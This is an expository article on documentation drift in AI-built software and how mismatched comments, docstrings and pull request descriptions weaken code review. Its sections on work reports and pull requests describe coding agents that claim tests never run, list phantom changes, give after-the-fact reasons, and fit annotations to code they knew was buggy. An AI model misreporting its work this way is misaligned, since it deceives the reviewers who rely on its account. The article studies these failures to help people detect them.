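# Documentation drift in AI-built software and its effect on oversight

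## What documentation drift is and why reviewers depend on the text

Documentation drift is any mismatch between a computer program and the text that describes it. Programmers write such text because code is slow to read and rarely records why its author wrote it that way. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps to complete a software task, now write large amounts of both code and documentation. The people who approve an agent's work often read its description before the code, and sometimes instead of it, so an error in the description can lead them to the wrong decision.

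In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) use the term more narrowly, for code that changes while its documentation does not. The wider sense also includes text that was wrong from the start. That sense suits agents better because an agent usually writes the code and its description together.

### The texts and their readers

Most teams change shared code through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change with a written description, which its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the main program. The reviewer also sees a diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. Several other texts also describe the code.

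| Text | What it is | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | A note inside the code that the computer ignores | Reviewers of the diff, and whoever edits those lines next |
| Docstring | A short description at the head of a function or file, which tools can display as help | Programmers who use the function without reading its body |
| README | A project's introductory page | People deciding whether the software does what they need |
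| Commit message | A note stored with one recorded change | Reviewers, and anyone searching the history for the origin of a fault |
| Pull request description | The author's account of the proposed change | The reviewer who accepts or rejects it |
| Work report | An agent's own account of what it did, checked and achieved | The person who set the task, or an agent that takes it over |
| Instruction file | A file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tells coding agents how the project works | Agents that write or review changes |

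These texts are partly meant to be read in place of the code. In *Writing good CL descriptions* ("CL", for changelist, is the company's word for a proposed change), Google asks authors to summarise a change so that readers need not go through all of it, and to record decisions that the source code does not show. A reviewer can check the summary against the diff, but the decisions may not be recorded anywhere else. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports interviews at Microsoft in which developers said that the rationale for a change was the most important thing to know, and that they got it mainly from the change description. In a survey reported in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026), 60% of developers rated descriptions very or extremely important.

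Some of the readers are agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by agents. Maintainers can look at a change without leaving a comment, so actual human attention is higher than the records show. Agents also answer questions from documentation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a system for keeping documentation current and gives the worst outcome of unnoticed drift as "a quietly incorrect agent response that no one challenges".

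### A retry function and its docstring

A program that asks another computer for something sometimes gets no answer in time. The usual remedy is to ask again, as this short Python function does:

```python
def send_with_retry(request):
    """Send the request, trying at most three times if it times out."""
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return request()
        except TimeoutError:
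            pass
    raise TimeoutError("no answer")
```

The sentence in triple quotation marks is the docstring, and it is true. Suppose a programmer finds three tries too few and changes `range(3)` to `range(5)` without updating the docstring. The docstring is now stale text, meaning that it was true when written but a later change to the code made it false. *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (2020) attributes most inconsistencies to edits of this kind. *CCISolver* (2025) defines this case formally. A method M has a comment C, and someone changes M into M′. If f(M′) is what the new code does and g(C) is what the old comment means, the pair is inconsistent when f(M′) ≠ g(C). In the example, f(M′) is five tries and g(C) is three.

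Text can become outdated within days. At the payments company Square, authors and reviewers recheck each commit message before merging, because authors who revise a change in response to review easily forget to update the message.

A different edit keeps the three tries but replaces the last line, so that after the final timeout the function returns the answer it saved from an earlier, successful request. The docstring is still true, but it omits what a caller most needs to know, which is that the function may return old data that looks new. Under Python's convention, a docstring should cover return values, side effects and exceptions as well as general behaviour. The original docstring already fell short of that, because it didn't mention the error raised after the final timeout. Researchers have to decide what the text should cover before they can count omissions.

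In the remaining case, text false when written, the description never matched the code it came with. Suppose an agent delivers the function with the docstring "Send the request, waiting twice as long before each new try." The sentence looks right because retry code commonly waits longer each time, but the function contains no wait. *CCISolver*'s definition does not cover this case because it starts from a change to existing code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, mention a programmer in an earlier experiment who relied on a comment describing behaviour that was missing from the code. They also found an agent that reported a list with "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button.

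The same faults occur in descriptions of whole changes. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) study message-code inconsistency, where a commit message or pull request description doesn't match its diff. One type is "phantom changes", which the description claims but the diff doesn't contain. Another is understated scope, where the description leaves out significant changes.

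The obvious protection against stale text is co-change, an update to the documentation in the same pull request as the code change. Co-change is easy to count, but it shows only that someone edited a documentation file. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn point out that an unrelated edit to release notes counts as co-change in their data, and an internal cleanup that needs no new documentation counts as drift. Their method also looks only at whole files, so it misses documentation inside code files. A programmer who changed the retry function to five tries and corrected its docstring in the same edit would still be counted as having skipped the documentation.

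### Three questions about the same text

"Accurate" and "faithful" are imprecise words for an agent's text because they don't distinguish three things that a reader might want to know. Suppose the agent delivers the original function, with its true docstring, and a work report. In the report, the agent states that it added a retry with three tries, that it tested the retry against a server that times out and the function recovered, and that it chose three because the service's guidelines recommend that number.

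Whether the text matches the code is the easiest to settle. The function tries three times, and anyone who reads it can confirm this.

The text may also lack support in the work record, which is the log of the agent's commands, edits and tool outputs. If the log shows a single test, against a server that answered at once, the statement about recovery from a timeout is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement in a work report that the record contradicts or does not establish. The retry may still work, and reading the function would not reveal that the timeout test never took place. Yang and colleagues call this "unfaithful reporting" and treat accuracy in reporting a task as separate from success at it, since an agent can describe an unfinished job correctly or misdescribe a finished one.

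An agent can give a wrong reason for its choice even when its code is correct and its test results are honest. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the model's output. The agent may have written three because a neighbouring function used three, and cited the guidelines afterwards. Reviewers can't tell this from the code, and the record shows at most whether the agent opened the guidelines. One of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said agents are wrong about why they did something "10% of the time", and added that people don't notice because the agent sounds very confident. The figure is one person's impression.

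### When the text matches and the code is wrong

Whether the code does what people wanted is a separate question. Retrying a request that timed out is harmless if it fetches a weather forecast but dangerous if it makes a payment, because the first payment may have gone through even though no answer came back, and the retry would then charge the customer twice. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses this fault in an illustrative release report, where a payment times out, the program retries, and the database ends up with two transactions. Code can be correct or faulty, and the text can match the code or not, which gives four combinations.

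| | Text matches the code | Text does not match the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Code correct** | The function fetches a forecast with up to three tries, and the docstring gives three. | The function rightly makes up to five tries, and the docstring gives three. |
| **Code faulty** | The function can charge a customer three times. The docstring gives "at most three times if it times out". | The function can charge a customer three times. The docstring reads "never charges twice". |

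When the code is correct but the text doesn't match it, the harm comes later, when a programmer plans around three tries or "repairs" the working code to agree with the docstring. If the code is also wrong, the text misleads anyone who trusts it, but a careful reader who notices the mismatch may find the double charge. The mismatch alone does not show whether to correct the code or the text. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes an early tool, iComment, whose alarms on programs such as Linux and Mozilla could mean either an outdated comment or a bug in code that failed to follow its documentation.

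Text that matches faulty code gives no such warning. The payment function agrees with its docstring, so a reviewer or automatic checker that compares the two will find nothing wrong. Only someone who knows from another source that a customer must never pay twice can see the problem. An accurate description does help that person, who may spot the fault faster in one plain sentence than in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an external specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself.

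There is reason to expect more of this combination when one model writes both the code and the text. Sion and April describe how this happens with tests. If an agent misreads a specification and derives both its program and its tests from the misreading, the two agree but are both wrong. The same logic applies to a docstring. When two people write the code and the text separately, a misreading by one tends to show up as a mismatch.

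Direct measurements cover tests and formal annotations, the closest equivalents of prose descriptions. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis projects. The projects' own tests missed these faults. A language model then wrote new tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the new tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-R1 for formal annotations of small C programs with planted bugs. One program, meant to check whether a word is a palindrome, began its comparison one place past the last letter. The model identified the bug in its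 reasoning, decided "we have to annotate it as is", and wrote annotations to fit the faulty code. When told to describe the intended behaviour, the model produced annotations closer to it, so the problem comes partly from what people ask for.

A second agent does not automatically restore independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that particular models repeated the same faulty reasoning across their solutions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the failures of separately written programs clustered around two conditions of the specification, which suggests the wording was difficult or ambiguous. Sion and April's experiment is more reassuring about shared misreadings. On three small services with precise specifications, the agent's code was correct in all 15 runs, and its tests were incomplete rather than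 wrong. The same model, without the first agent's conversation, caught more of the planted faults. A model from another company did not, though the experiment compared only one pair of models.

### What changes when an agent writes the text

The most obvious change is the volume of code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Nobody reads that much code closely every week, so reviewers rely on summaries. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described judging an agent's work by looking over its closing summary and seeing that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

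Fluent AI-written descriptions remove a clue that readers used to have about the quality of a change. In the human-written pull requests that Pirouzkhah and colleagues analysed, changes with tests were more likely to have a description, and changes with more signs of poor code were less likely to. The associations were modest, but a blank or careless description was some evidence of a careless change. An agent can write a tidy paragraph for any change with almost no effort, so a tidy description is probably much weaker evidence of a careful change.

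Reviewers of agent-written code also have no human author to ask. A colleague who wrote the retry function might remember that the number three came from an outage last spring. A reviewer can ask an agent, but its answer is newly generated text, which raises the same doubt about whether it gives the real reasons. An agent in a new session also has access only to what was written down in earlier sessions. The person who submitted the change may not know the reasons either. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had only a "very surface level" understanding of the code because they had not written it.

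### Precision, recall and prevalence

Researchers usually cannot read every change to measure how common drift is, so they build a detector to flag suspected mismatches. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real mismatches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real mismatches, and recall is the share of real mismatches that the detector flags. A detector that flags every case has perfect recall but is useless because it doesn't separate mismatches from other cases.

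The share of cases a detector flags can differ greatly from the true prevalence. Gong and colleagues ran two detectors over the same 23,247 pull requests. One applied simple rules, such as checking whether a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files, and flagged 1.7%. The other used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared, and flagged 60%. On 600 pull requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, the rules found 55% of the real mismatches, and 74% of their flags were correct. The embedding method found 79% of the mismatches, but only 8% of its flags were correct.

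Precision also depends on how common mismatches are. For example, a detector might find 80% of mismatches and wrongly flag 5% of accurate descriptions. If 200 of 10,000 descriptions are wrong, it raises 160 true alarms and 490 false ones, so its precision is 25%. If 4,000 are wrong, it raises 3,200 true alarms and 300 false ones, so its precision is 91%.

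## Literate programming and documentation that runs

One way to prevent drift is to keep the text and the code in the same file and write them together. In *Literate Programming* (1984), Donald Knuth proposed that programmers write mainly for human readers, as essayists do, and let software extract the program from the essay.

Knuth's system, WEB, uses a single source file made of short sections. A section usually has an explanation followed by a piece of code, and the sections come in whatever order explains the program best. Each piece of code can have a plain English name that other pieces use to refer to it. A tool called TANGLE assembles the pieces in the order the compiler needs and discards the explanations. Another tool, WEAVE, turns the same file into a typeset document with an index.

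Knuth's own example prints the first thousand prime numbers. The retry function would look like this in a simplified notation:

```
The service often misses a request, so we ask again. We stop
after three tries because more would overload it.

<<send with retry>>=
def send_with_retry(request):
    for attempt in range(3):
        <<try once and return any answer>>
    raise TimeoutError("no answer")

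Only a timeout is worth repeating. Other errors go to the caller.

<<try once and return any answer>>=
try:
    return request()
except TimeoutError:
    pass
```

Tangling replaces the name inside the loop with the second piece of code, which gives the complete function. Weaving prints both pieces with their explanations.

Knuth wrote that the program and its documentation "are consistent with each other" because they come from one source. This is true of the code printed in the document, which is the code that runs, but it isn't guaranteed for the prose around it. If someone changes `range(3)` to `range(5)` without updating the text, TANGLE still builds a working program, and WEAVE prints "three tries" above a loop that makes five. The update was easy to make because the sentence was on the screen while the programmer edited the loop, but neither tool checks the prose against the code.

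Even the printed code could fall behind the source. Typesetting a 60-page program took about four minutes, so people developing a program usually worked from printouts that Knuth called "slightly obsolete".

### Whether explaining a program improves it

Knuth also argued that explaining a program while writing it makes the program better. He had noticed that his programs for books and lectures contained fewer errors, because he had to clarify his thoughts to present them, and WEB made him do this all the time. He gave error handling as an example. A routine that updates some data in two lines may need many more to deal with bad input. He thought programmers unconsciously keep that part short so that it doesn't look like the routine's main purpose. In WEB it gets its own section and can be as long as it needs to be.

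Donald Knuth reported that writing and debugging programs took him no longer in total with literate programming than before, even though he wrote much more documentation. His evidence was his own experience with a system he could change whenever it gave him trouble. He did not compare it with the work of other programmers, and he told readers to discount much of what he wrote as "the ravings of a fanatic".

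Jon Bentley, a columnist for *Communications of the ACM*, asked Knuth for a literate program to print the most common words in a file, and asked Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs to review it. In the resulting column (Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy, 1986), McIlroy agreed that having to explain design choices must help to refine them, and wrote that an explanation so close to the code "can't gloss over the tough places".

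McIlroy also pointed out that WEB can't guarantee that the documentation agrees with the program, and he had found a case where it didn't. The description of one routine, read literally, required a number at the start of the text, but the routine also accepted blanks before it. He noticed no other mismatch. A footnote records a different slip, in which Knuth had taken N for the fifteenth letter of the alphabet. Knuth insisted on printing the program unchanged, since it showed that WEB doesn't eliminate mistakes. One mismatch in a program of that size is a good result, but it comes from a single reader and an unusually careful author writing for publication.

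McIlroy objected mainly to the design. Knuth had written everything from scratch, and McIlroy did the same job with six standard Unix commands. "Knuth has shown us here how to program intelligibly, but not wisely," he concluded. Programmers still argue about whether the comparison was fair. Spinellis, in *Was Knuth Really Framed by Jon Bentley?*, repeats the objection that this task happened to suit Unix tools. Either way, McIlroy could follow the design well enough to reject it, which is what a reviewer needs from a description.

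### From WEB to notebooks

Readers liked the columns so much that the magazine started a regular one on literate programming, which *Printing Common Words* (Van Wyk, 1987) introduced. Most programmers never took up the method, and *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu et al., 2026) describes it as still not widely adopted. Knuth had foreseen part of the difficulty. A WEB user had to know a typesetting language, the programming language Pascal and WEB's own rules, and could make errors in all three. He suspected that WEB might suit only computer scientists who like to write.

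Norman Ramsey's tool noweb removed much of this burden. In *Literate Programming Simplified*, Ramsey (1994) wrote that WEB's complexity discouraged people from experimenting. He made noweb simpler and independent of any programming language.

Later tools ran the code and put its results in the document. Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch introduced in 2002 for the statistical language R, recalculates a report's tables and figures from the current data when the author rebuilds the report. But a sentence that calls an effect "large" stays the same even if the new table shows a small one.

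Computational notebooks such as Jupyter mix cells of text with cells of code and show each code cell's output below it. They can display results that their code no longer produces. Suppose one cell sets `tries = 3` and the next prints that value. If the author changes the first cell to 5 and doesn't rerun the second, the page shows 5 in the code and 3 in the output. Deleting a cell can cause a similar problem, because the values it created stay in memory and later cells go on using them. The notebook then works for its author but fails for anyone who runs it in a new session. Restarting the notebook and running every cell in order clears up both problems, but a person still has to check the text cells.

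In *Literate Execution*, Bond, Pake and colleagues (2026) go further and propose documentation that a program computes as it runs. Their language, Fluid, records which inputs each output depends on, so a reader can trace how a result came about.

### Examples that run

Another approach is to put examples in the documentation and run them as tests. Python's doctest tool looks in docstrings for lines that begin with `>>>`, runs them, and compares the result with the text underneath. Here `FlakyServer` is a stand-in that times out a set number of times before it answers:

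```python
def send_with_retry(request):
    """Send the request, trying at most three times if it times out.

    >>> send_with_retry(FlakyServer(timeouts=2).ask)
    'answer'
    """
```

This example passes, and it would still pass if someone changed the function to allow five tries, because the server answers on the third. The docstring would then be stale, and the test would not reveal it. An example with three timeouts, which should end in an error, would fail as soon as the function made a fourth try. So the test checks the claim "at most three times" only if someone has included an example where every allowed try fails.

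A passing example shows only that one input produced one output on the latest run. It doesn't cover inputs that nobody wrote down, such as a payment that goes through before the timeout. It also can't confirm that more than three tries would overload the service, or that retrying is sensible at all. A failing example shows that the code and the documentation don't match, but not which is wrong, and an agent can make the failure disappear by pasting in the new output.

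Property tests check more cases because they try a general statement on many generated inputs. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) describes notlob, a language that has property tests built in and keeps prose, code and tests in one file. One of Burke's programs converts numbers to Roman numerals. Its prose states that the result is non-empty for every positive integer, and the property test below it tries numbers from 1 to 4,000. The statement is also true of larger numbers, but the test doesn't check them.

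### Prose written by language models

Language models have removed the main burden of literate programming, which was writing all the prose. It is still unknown whether programs written this way have fewer mismatches between prose and code. The recent studies measure whether people like the prose, whether it helps models write code, or whether the finished code works, but none compares the number of mismatches in these programs with the number in ordinary ones.

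In *Renaissance of Literate Programming in the Era of LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models documentation and asked them to write 12 small functions in Scheme. GPT-4o got all 12 right with step-by-step literate documentation and nine with only the descriptions in the language standard. Good documentation probably helps a model write code, but in this experiment people had designed the documentation for the purpose.

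*Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, describes using models to write prose outlines of existing code. Each outline is a list of short statements, each summarising one block of a function. Six engineers and researchers supplied 30 Python functions from real projects and rated the outlines of the functions they had supplied. For the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, they judged 80% of outlines completely correct, 17% mostly correct and one incorrect, though five of the six raters had also co-written the paper. Newer models would probably do better.

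In a second trial, 30 professional reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its original source code, rated outlines of functions from Android apps. They judged 84% of the outlines completely correct and none incorrect. They had not written the functions, so they were less likely to catch a plausible error than someone who had.

If the model produces the outline by repeating the whole function with comments added, it may alter the code and describe a function that doesn't exist. Shi and colleagues therefore tried having the model return only the outline statements and their line numbers. This was four to five times faster and left the code untouched, but the outlines were slightly worse.

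The researchers' most ambitious idea is to have a model update the outline whenever a programmer edits the code, and update the code whenever the programmer edits the outline. In one demonstration, changing "JSON" to "CSV" in one outline statement led the model to replace the code that read the file. The researchers built a prototype but did not measure how often its updates were right.

If such updates were reliable, they would remove most stale text, but they would also remove mismatches that can alert reviewers to mistakes. Suppose a programmer accidentally changes the number of tries in the code from three to five. An ordinary comment would still read "three tries", and a reviewer might ask about it. Automatic updating would change the comment to "five tries", erasing the only record of what the programmer intended.

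Shi and colleagues suggest marking AI-written comments with an asterisk, and adding an exclamation mark once people have approved them. The marks would help reviewers decide what to trust, as long as the people approving the comments had read the code. In a small code-review trial, the team also used outlines to divide large changes into topics. Four engineers found the division useful for 14 of 24 complex changes, but the team didn't measure whether it helped them find faults.

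Yuan and colleagues are more suspicious of model-written summaries, which they warn can hide the small deviations that a user most needs to see. Their system translates code into structured English mostly by fixed rules, so that every condition and loop appears in the text. A model writes only the phrases that are hard to produce by rule, such as descriptions of library calls. The user then compares the text with what they wanted, and another model points out the lines most likely to be wrong. The user's intention gives this check a source of information separate from the code and its description.

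They first checked whether bugs would be visible in such text. Of the 191 bugs they collected from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 156 were visible, as were 169 of the 203 from Claude Opus 4.7. Many of the visible bugs came from choices the request had left open, such as returning a fallback value without reporting an error. Most of the hidden bugs involved details of Python and its libraries.

In the main experiment, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the benchmark. A language model with access to the correct solution stood in for most of the users. Only eight people took part in the main user study, on eight tasks. The gains also came from the whole system. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 92% with the full system and 72% without the step that links each part of the request to the matching text. Yuan and colleagues did not measure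 the text's accuracy separately, arguing that fixed rules enforce most of it.

Text derived from code in this way can't explain why the code is as it is. Burke recommends that prose mostly give motives and design constraints instead of repeating the code. Such prose is the most useful to a reviewer and the hardest to check. His paper has no experiment, but he reports what happened when he built programs with Claude Code. Agents he set up as critics found places where prose and code had drifted apart, even though both were in the same file. In a puzzle game, the prose stated formal properties that the game depended on, but the coding agent added no tests for them. In an astronomy project, his specification contained an unexamined assumption about the direction of a mountain, and the agent carried it over without questioning it.

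## Comments and code in human-written projects

Most programs have comments, which stay accurate only if someone updates them. Version control systems keep every past version of a project, so researchers can look up when a piece of code changed and whether its comment changed too.

### How often comments change with the code

Later papers repeat a figure of 97% from a 2007 study in which Beat Fluri and two co-authors examined the Java programs ArgoUML, Azureus and JDT Core. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) reports that code changes prompted 23%, 52% and 43% of all comment changes in the three programs, and that 97% of those prompted changes came in the same revision as the code. The 97% therefore leaves out every comment that nobody updated. If programmers rewrote 1,000 functions and updated 100 of the comments, 97 of them in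 the same revision, the figure would be 97% even if the other 900 comments had become false.

*Analyzing the co-evolution of comments and source code* (Fluri, Würsch and colleagues, 2009) followed eight systems and found that in six of them, code and comments changed together in 90% of cases. *Change Analysis with Evolizer and ChangeDistiller* (Gall, Fluri and Pinzger, 2009) adds that half the systems had comments on less than 50% of their code, so much of that code had no comments that could become outdated. The exception to prompt updating was the API, the part of a program that other programs call. According to *Change distilling* (2008), a dissertation that also covers eight systems, programmers in half of them updated API comments several revisions after changing the code. Anyone who called those functions in the meantime may have relied on outdated comments.

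Wen and colleagues started from code changes instead. In 1,500 popular Java projects with 3.3 million commits, they checked how often a change to a method (a function inside a class) came with a change to the comments on that method or its class. Method comments changed in 7% of cases and class comments in 13%, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a comment change, depending on how much the two groups overlap. They present this as confirming the 2007 results, but those were shares of comment changes, not code changes, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

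The edit from `range(3)` to `range(5)` in the retry function is one of the kinds of change that least often came with a comment update. When programmers changed only fixed values, such as numbers or text, they edited the method's comments about 3% of the time. Many of the untouched comments were presumably still true, because comments often don't mention the value.

Researchers have turned edits to code and comments into labels in opposite ways. *On the Relationship between Comment Update Practices and Software Bugs* (Ibrahim, Bettenburg and colleagues, 2011) counts any code change without a comment change as inconsistent. *Are your comments outdated?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a comment as outdated if the programmer edited it along with the code, and as up to date if not. When a programmer forgets to update a comment, the change therefore counts as inconsistent in the first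 dataset, while the comment counts as up to date in the second.

Studies of the same project can report very different rates. Ibrahim's group and Malik, Chowdhury and colleagues (*Understanding the Rationale for Updating a Function's Comment*, 2008) worked in the same laboratory and used the same extraction tool on the same twelve years of FreeBSD, an operating system. In Malik's data, programmers updated the comment in about 80% of changes to functions. Ibrahim's group found about twice as many inconsistent changes as consistent ones. Ibrahim's group also counted comment edits without code edits as inconsistent, and Malik's group left out routine changes such as re-indentation, but it isn't clear that these differences explain so large a gap.

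### Names that no longer exist

A more direct method is to look for text that names something the program no longer contains. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) searched the README files and wikis of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and of 2,279 Google projects. They flagged a name if the code contained it when someone last edited the document but no longer did. Of the most popular projects, 28.9% had at least one such name at the time of the study, and 82.3% had contained one at some point. The names typically stayed for years before anyone fixed them. In Google's logging library glog, a developer renamed a setting in June 2018, and an installation page kept the old name until the researchers reported it.

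A project counts if its documentation contains one outdated name, even if it has hundreds of pages, so these percentages don't show what share of the documentation was wrong. The method also misses sentences that use the right names but describe the wrong behaviour, such as the retry function's outdated "at most three times". By definition, it excludes names that never matched the code.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, similarly searched comments in the Linux kernel. They found 83,241 mentions of something written like a function name, of which 8,258 matched no function in the current code. They traced the names back to the commits that introduced them and identified 869 stale references. Some of the other names had matched nothing even when the programmer wrote the comment. These can't be distinguished from stale references using the current code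 alone, because the name is missing from it in both cases.

One of the stale comments dates from January 2010 and mentions a function that a developer deleted that April. The comment was still there more than fifteen years later, next to a branch of code that could no longer run. In 60.5% of the stale cases, the comment and the function had been in different files, so someone reviewing the deletion might never have seen the comment. Studies that compare each function only with its own comment miss these cases.

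Wen and colleagues looked for mismatches other than missing names by reading 500 commits whose messages mentioned updated or outdated comments. They sorted the 362 that did change comments into 69 types, 25 of which concerned mismatches with the code. In the Bitcoin library bitcoinj, for example, a programmer corrected a misspelled setting that had stopped connection timeouts from working, but left the misspelling in a usage example in a comment. In a QR code generator, a comment was wrong from the start because a programmer had copied it from a similar line.

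The sample can't show how common each kind of mismatch is, because it covers only those that someone noticed and fixed, and the search words "update" and "outdate" favour stale text. In 35 commits, the old comment described the program's logic wrongly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had gone stale or had never been true. Two people classified each commit, and they disagreed on about half.

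### Irregular updates and later bugs

Bad comments have done damage in individual cases. The iComment researchers found two outdated comments in Mozilla that had led to new bugs. A PostgreSQL developer who repaired a table in 2007 added comments so that "hopefully the next poor sod doesn't fall into the same trap". Bad comments can also do harm that bug counts miss. In an earlier study that Ibrahim and colleagues quote, developers said that once they found a wrong comment, they stopped trusting the others and ignored them.

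Ibrahim's group looked for a general pattern in FreeBSD, the database PostgreSQL and the programming tool Eclipse. They divided each program into subsystems, which are folders or packages of related files. In each subsystem they counted consistent changes (C), where a function's code and comment changed together, and inconsistent changes (I), where only one of them did. They used these counts to predict later bugs, estimated from the number of bug fixes:

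```
predicted bugs = b0 + b1*C + b2*I + b3*C*I
```

All counts are on a logarithmic scale. Without the last term, splitting the changes into two kinds gave no statistically significant improvement in bug prediction over counting all changes together. With it, most of the improvements were significant, and the significant ones cut the prediction error by 27% on average. In one FreeBSD model, b1 was −0.04 and b3 was 0.14, so consistent changes were associated with slightly fewer bugs in subsystems with no inconsistent changes and with more bugs in subsystems with many.

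Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a change is risky when it breaks a habit, such as by leaving a comment alone where programmers usually update it. This goes further than their data, which are totals for whole subsystems and don't show individual breaks in habit. A subsystem with many changes of both kinds has also had a lot of work done on it, which may be why it has more bugs. The researchers write that their models can't show a causal effect.

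### Mismatches in the days before a bug

*Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) compares the meaning of comments and code instead of counting edits. The researchers found commits that fixed bugs in eight Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, then used SZZ, a standard algorithm, to trace the commits that had introduced those bugs. They sampled equal numbers of bug-introducing commits and other commits.

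The researchers compared each sampled commit with every commit from the previous seven days and made one record for each pair of method versions that differed. GPT-3.5 then compared the comment in the sampled version with both versions of the code. A record counted as a mismatch if the comment fitted only the older code, or if it fitted neither version and nobody had changed the comment.

According to the per-project totals, 12.9% of the records from bug-introducing commits were mismatches, compared with 8.9% of the other records. The researchers express the difference as an odds ratio, the odds of a mismatch in the first group divided by the odds in the second. A ratio of 1 means no association. They repeated the analysis with a 14-day window and looked at the earlier week separately.

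| Period before the sampled commit | Odds ratio, all projects | Range across projects | Projects below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days | 1.52 | 0.72 to 2.68 | 1 of 8 |
| Last 14 days | 1.14 | 0.73 to 2.02 | 3 of 8 |
| Earlier week only | 0.95 | 0.30 to 2.84 | 3 of 8 |

So the association is modest in the last week and absent in the week before that. Another set of totals in the same paper gives 1.42 for the last seven days instead of 1.52.

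GPT-3.5's labels are one source of doubt. The model had 94% precision and 83% recall on 1,000 hand-checked examples from another dataset, but the researchers had no correct answers for the Apache records, so they judged its labels there by reading its explanations.

The number of records also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The seven-day analysis has about 76,500 records, but under the usual sample-size formula, the sampling rule requires at most about 68 bug-introducing commits per project. That is roughly 1,100 commits across all projects, including the sampled commits that didn't introduce bugs. One large bug-introducing commit can supply many records, and all of them count as bug-introducing even if the bug and the bad comment are in different methods.

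### Why the association does not show that comments cause bugs

The sampled commit may have made the comment stale. Suppose a programmer raises the number of tries from three to five, forgets to update the docstring, and breaks the error handling in the same commit. The study would record a mismatch and a bug. But the docstring was true when the programmer read it, so it can't have misled them.

Hurry could explain both mistakes and why the association between them fades, since rushed developers forget to update comments and write faulty code in the same week. The researchers took the fading as a sign that stale comments do most of their harm soon after they arise. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because developers forget the context of a change as time passes. Hurry is at least as good an explanation, because a false comment is just as false after two weeks. The fading doesn't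 rule out harm from the comments, though, because programmers may return most often to code that has just changed, and so see its stale comments more.

Complex code may also cause both stale comments and bugs, since it is harder to change correctly and needs more explanation. Malik and colleagues could predict with 80% accuracy whether programmers would update a function's comment. The best predictors included how many of the function's calls and branches had changed and how old the function was. The programmer's identity and the day of the week also helped. Earlier research had linked complexity, particular developers and Fridays to bugs. Stale comments and bugs may also accumulate together in files that nobody maintains.

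An experiment could separate these explanations. Programmers would all get the same function and task, but each would be randomly assigned an accurate comment, a stale one or none. With enough programmers, a consistent difference in bugs between the groups would have to come from the comment. A large project could also try this on its own code by listing its stale comments, fixing a random half now and the rest a year later, and comparing the bugs that appeared in the code around each half in the meantime.

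If researchers can't randomise, they could at least study only comments that were already stale when the programmer started work. They would then compare functions of similar complexity, authorship and bug history, and check whether the stale comment would encourage each bug. For example, if a comment says a function makes three tries when it makes five, a programmer might write a caller that allows only enough time for three. The same precautions apply to counts of later fixes in files that agents changed without updating the documentation.

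### The date of the last edit

Most of the drift these studies found in human-written projects is stale text, partly because the researchers looked for it. Version control can help reveal stale text because it records when each line last changed. If a docstring has not changed since 2019 but the loop below it changed last week, a reviewer has a reason to compare them. The difference in dates is weak evidence, because many old comments are still true. Comparing dates also fails when the change was in another file, as with most of the stale references in Linux.

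When an agent writes a function and its docstring in one commit, both have the same date. If the docstring says the function waits between tries but the code doesn't, the commit history won't show the mismatch, and a reviewer can find it only by reading the function. The dates become useful again once someone, human or agent, changes the code without updating the docstring.

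## How well agents' pull request descriptions match their code

Most research on agents' pull request descriptions uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a version with 932,791 pull requests, collected up to 1 August 2025. They hoped it would help answer, among other questions, how consistent agents' descriptions are with the actual changes.

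### The AIDev dataset

Researchers mostly use a subset of AIDev, the 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, which users give to show interest in a project. For this subset, the dataset also includes diffs, reviews and comments. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

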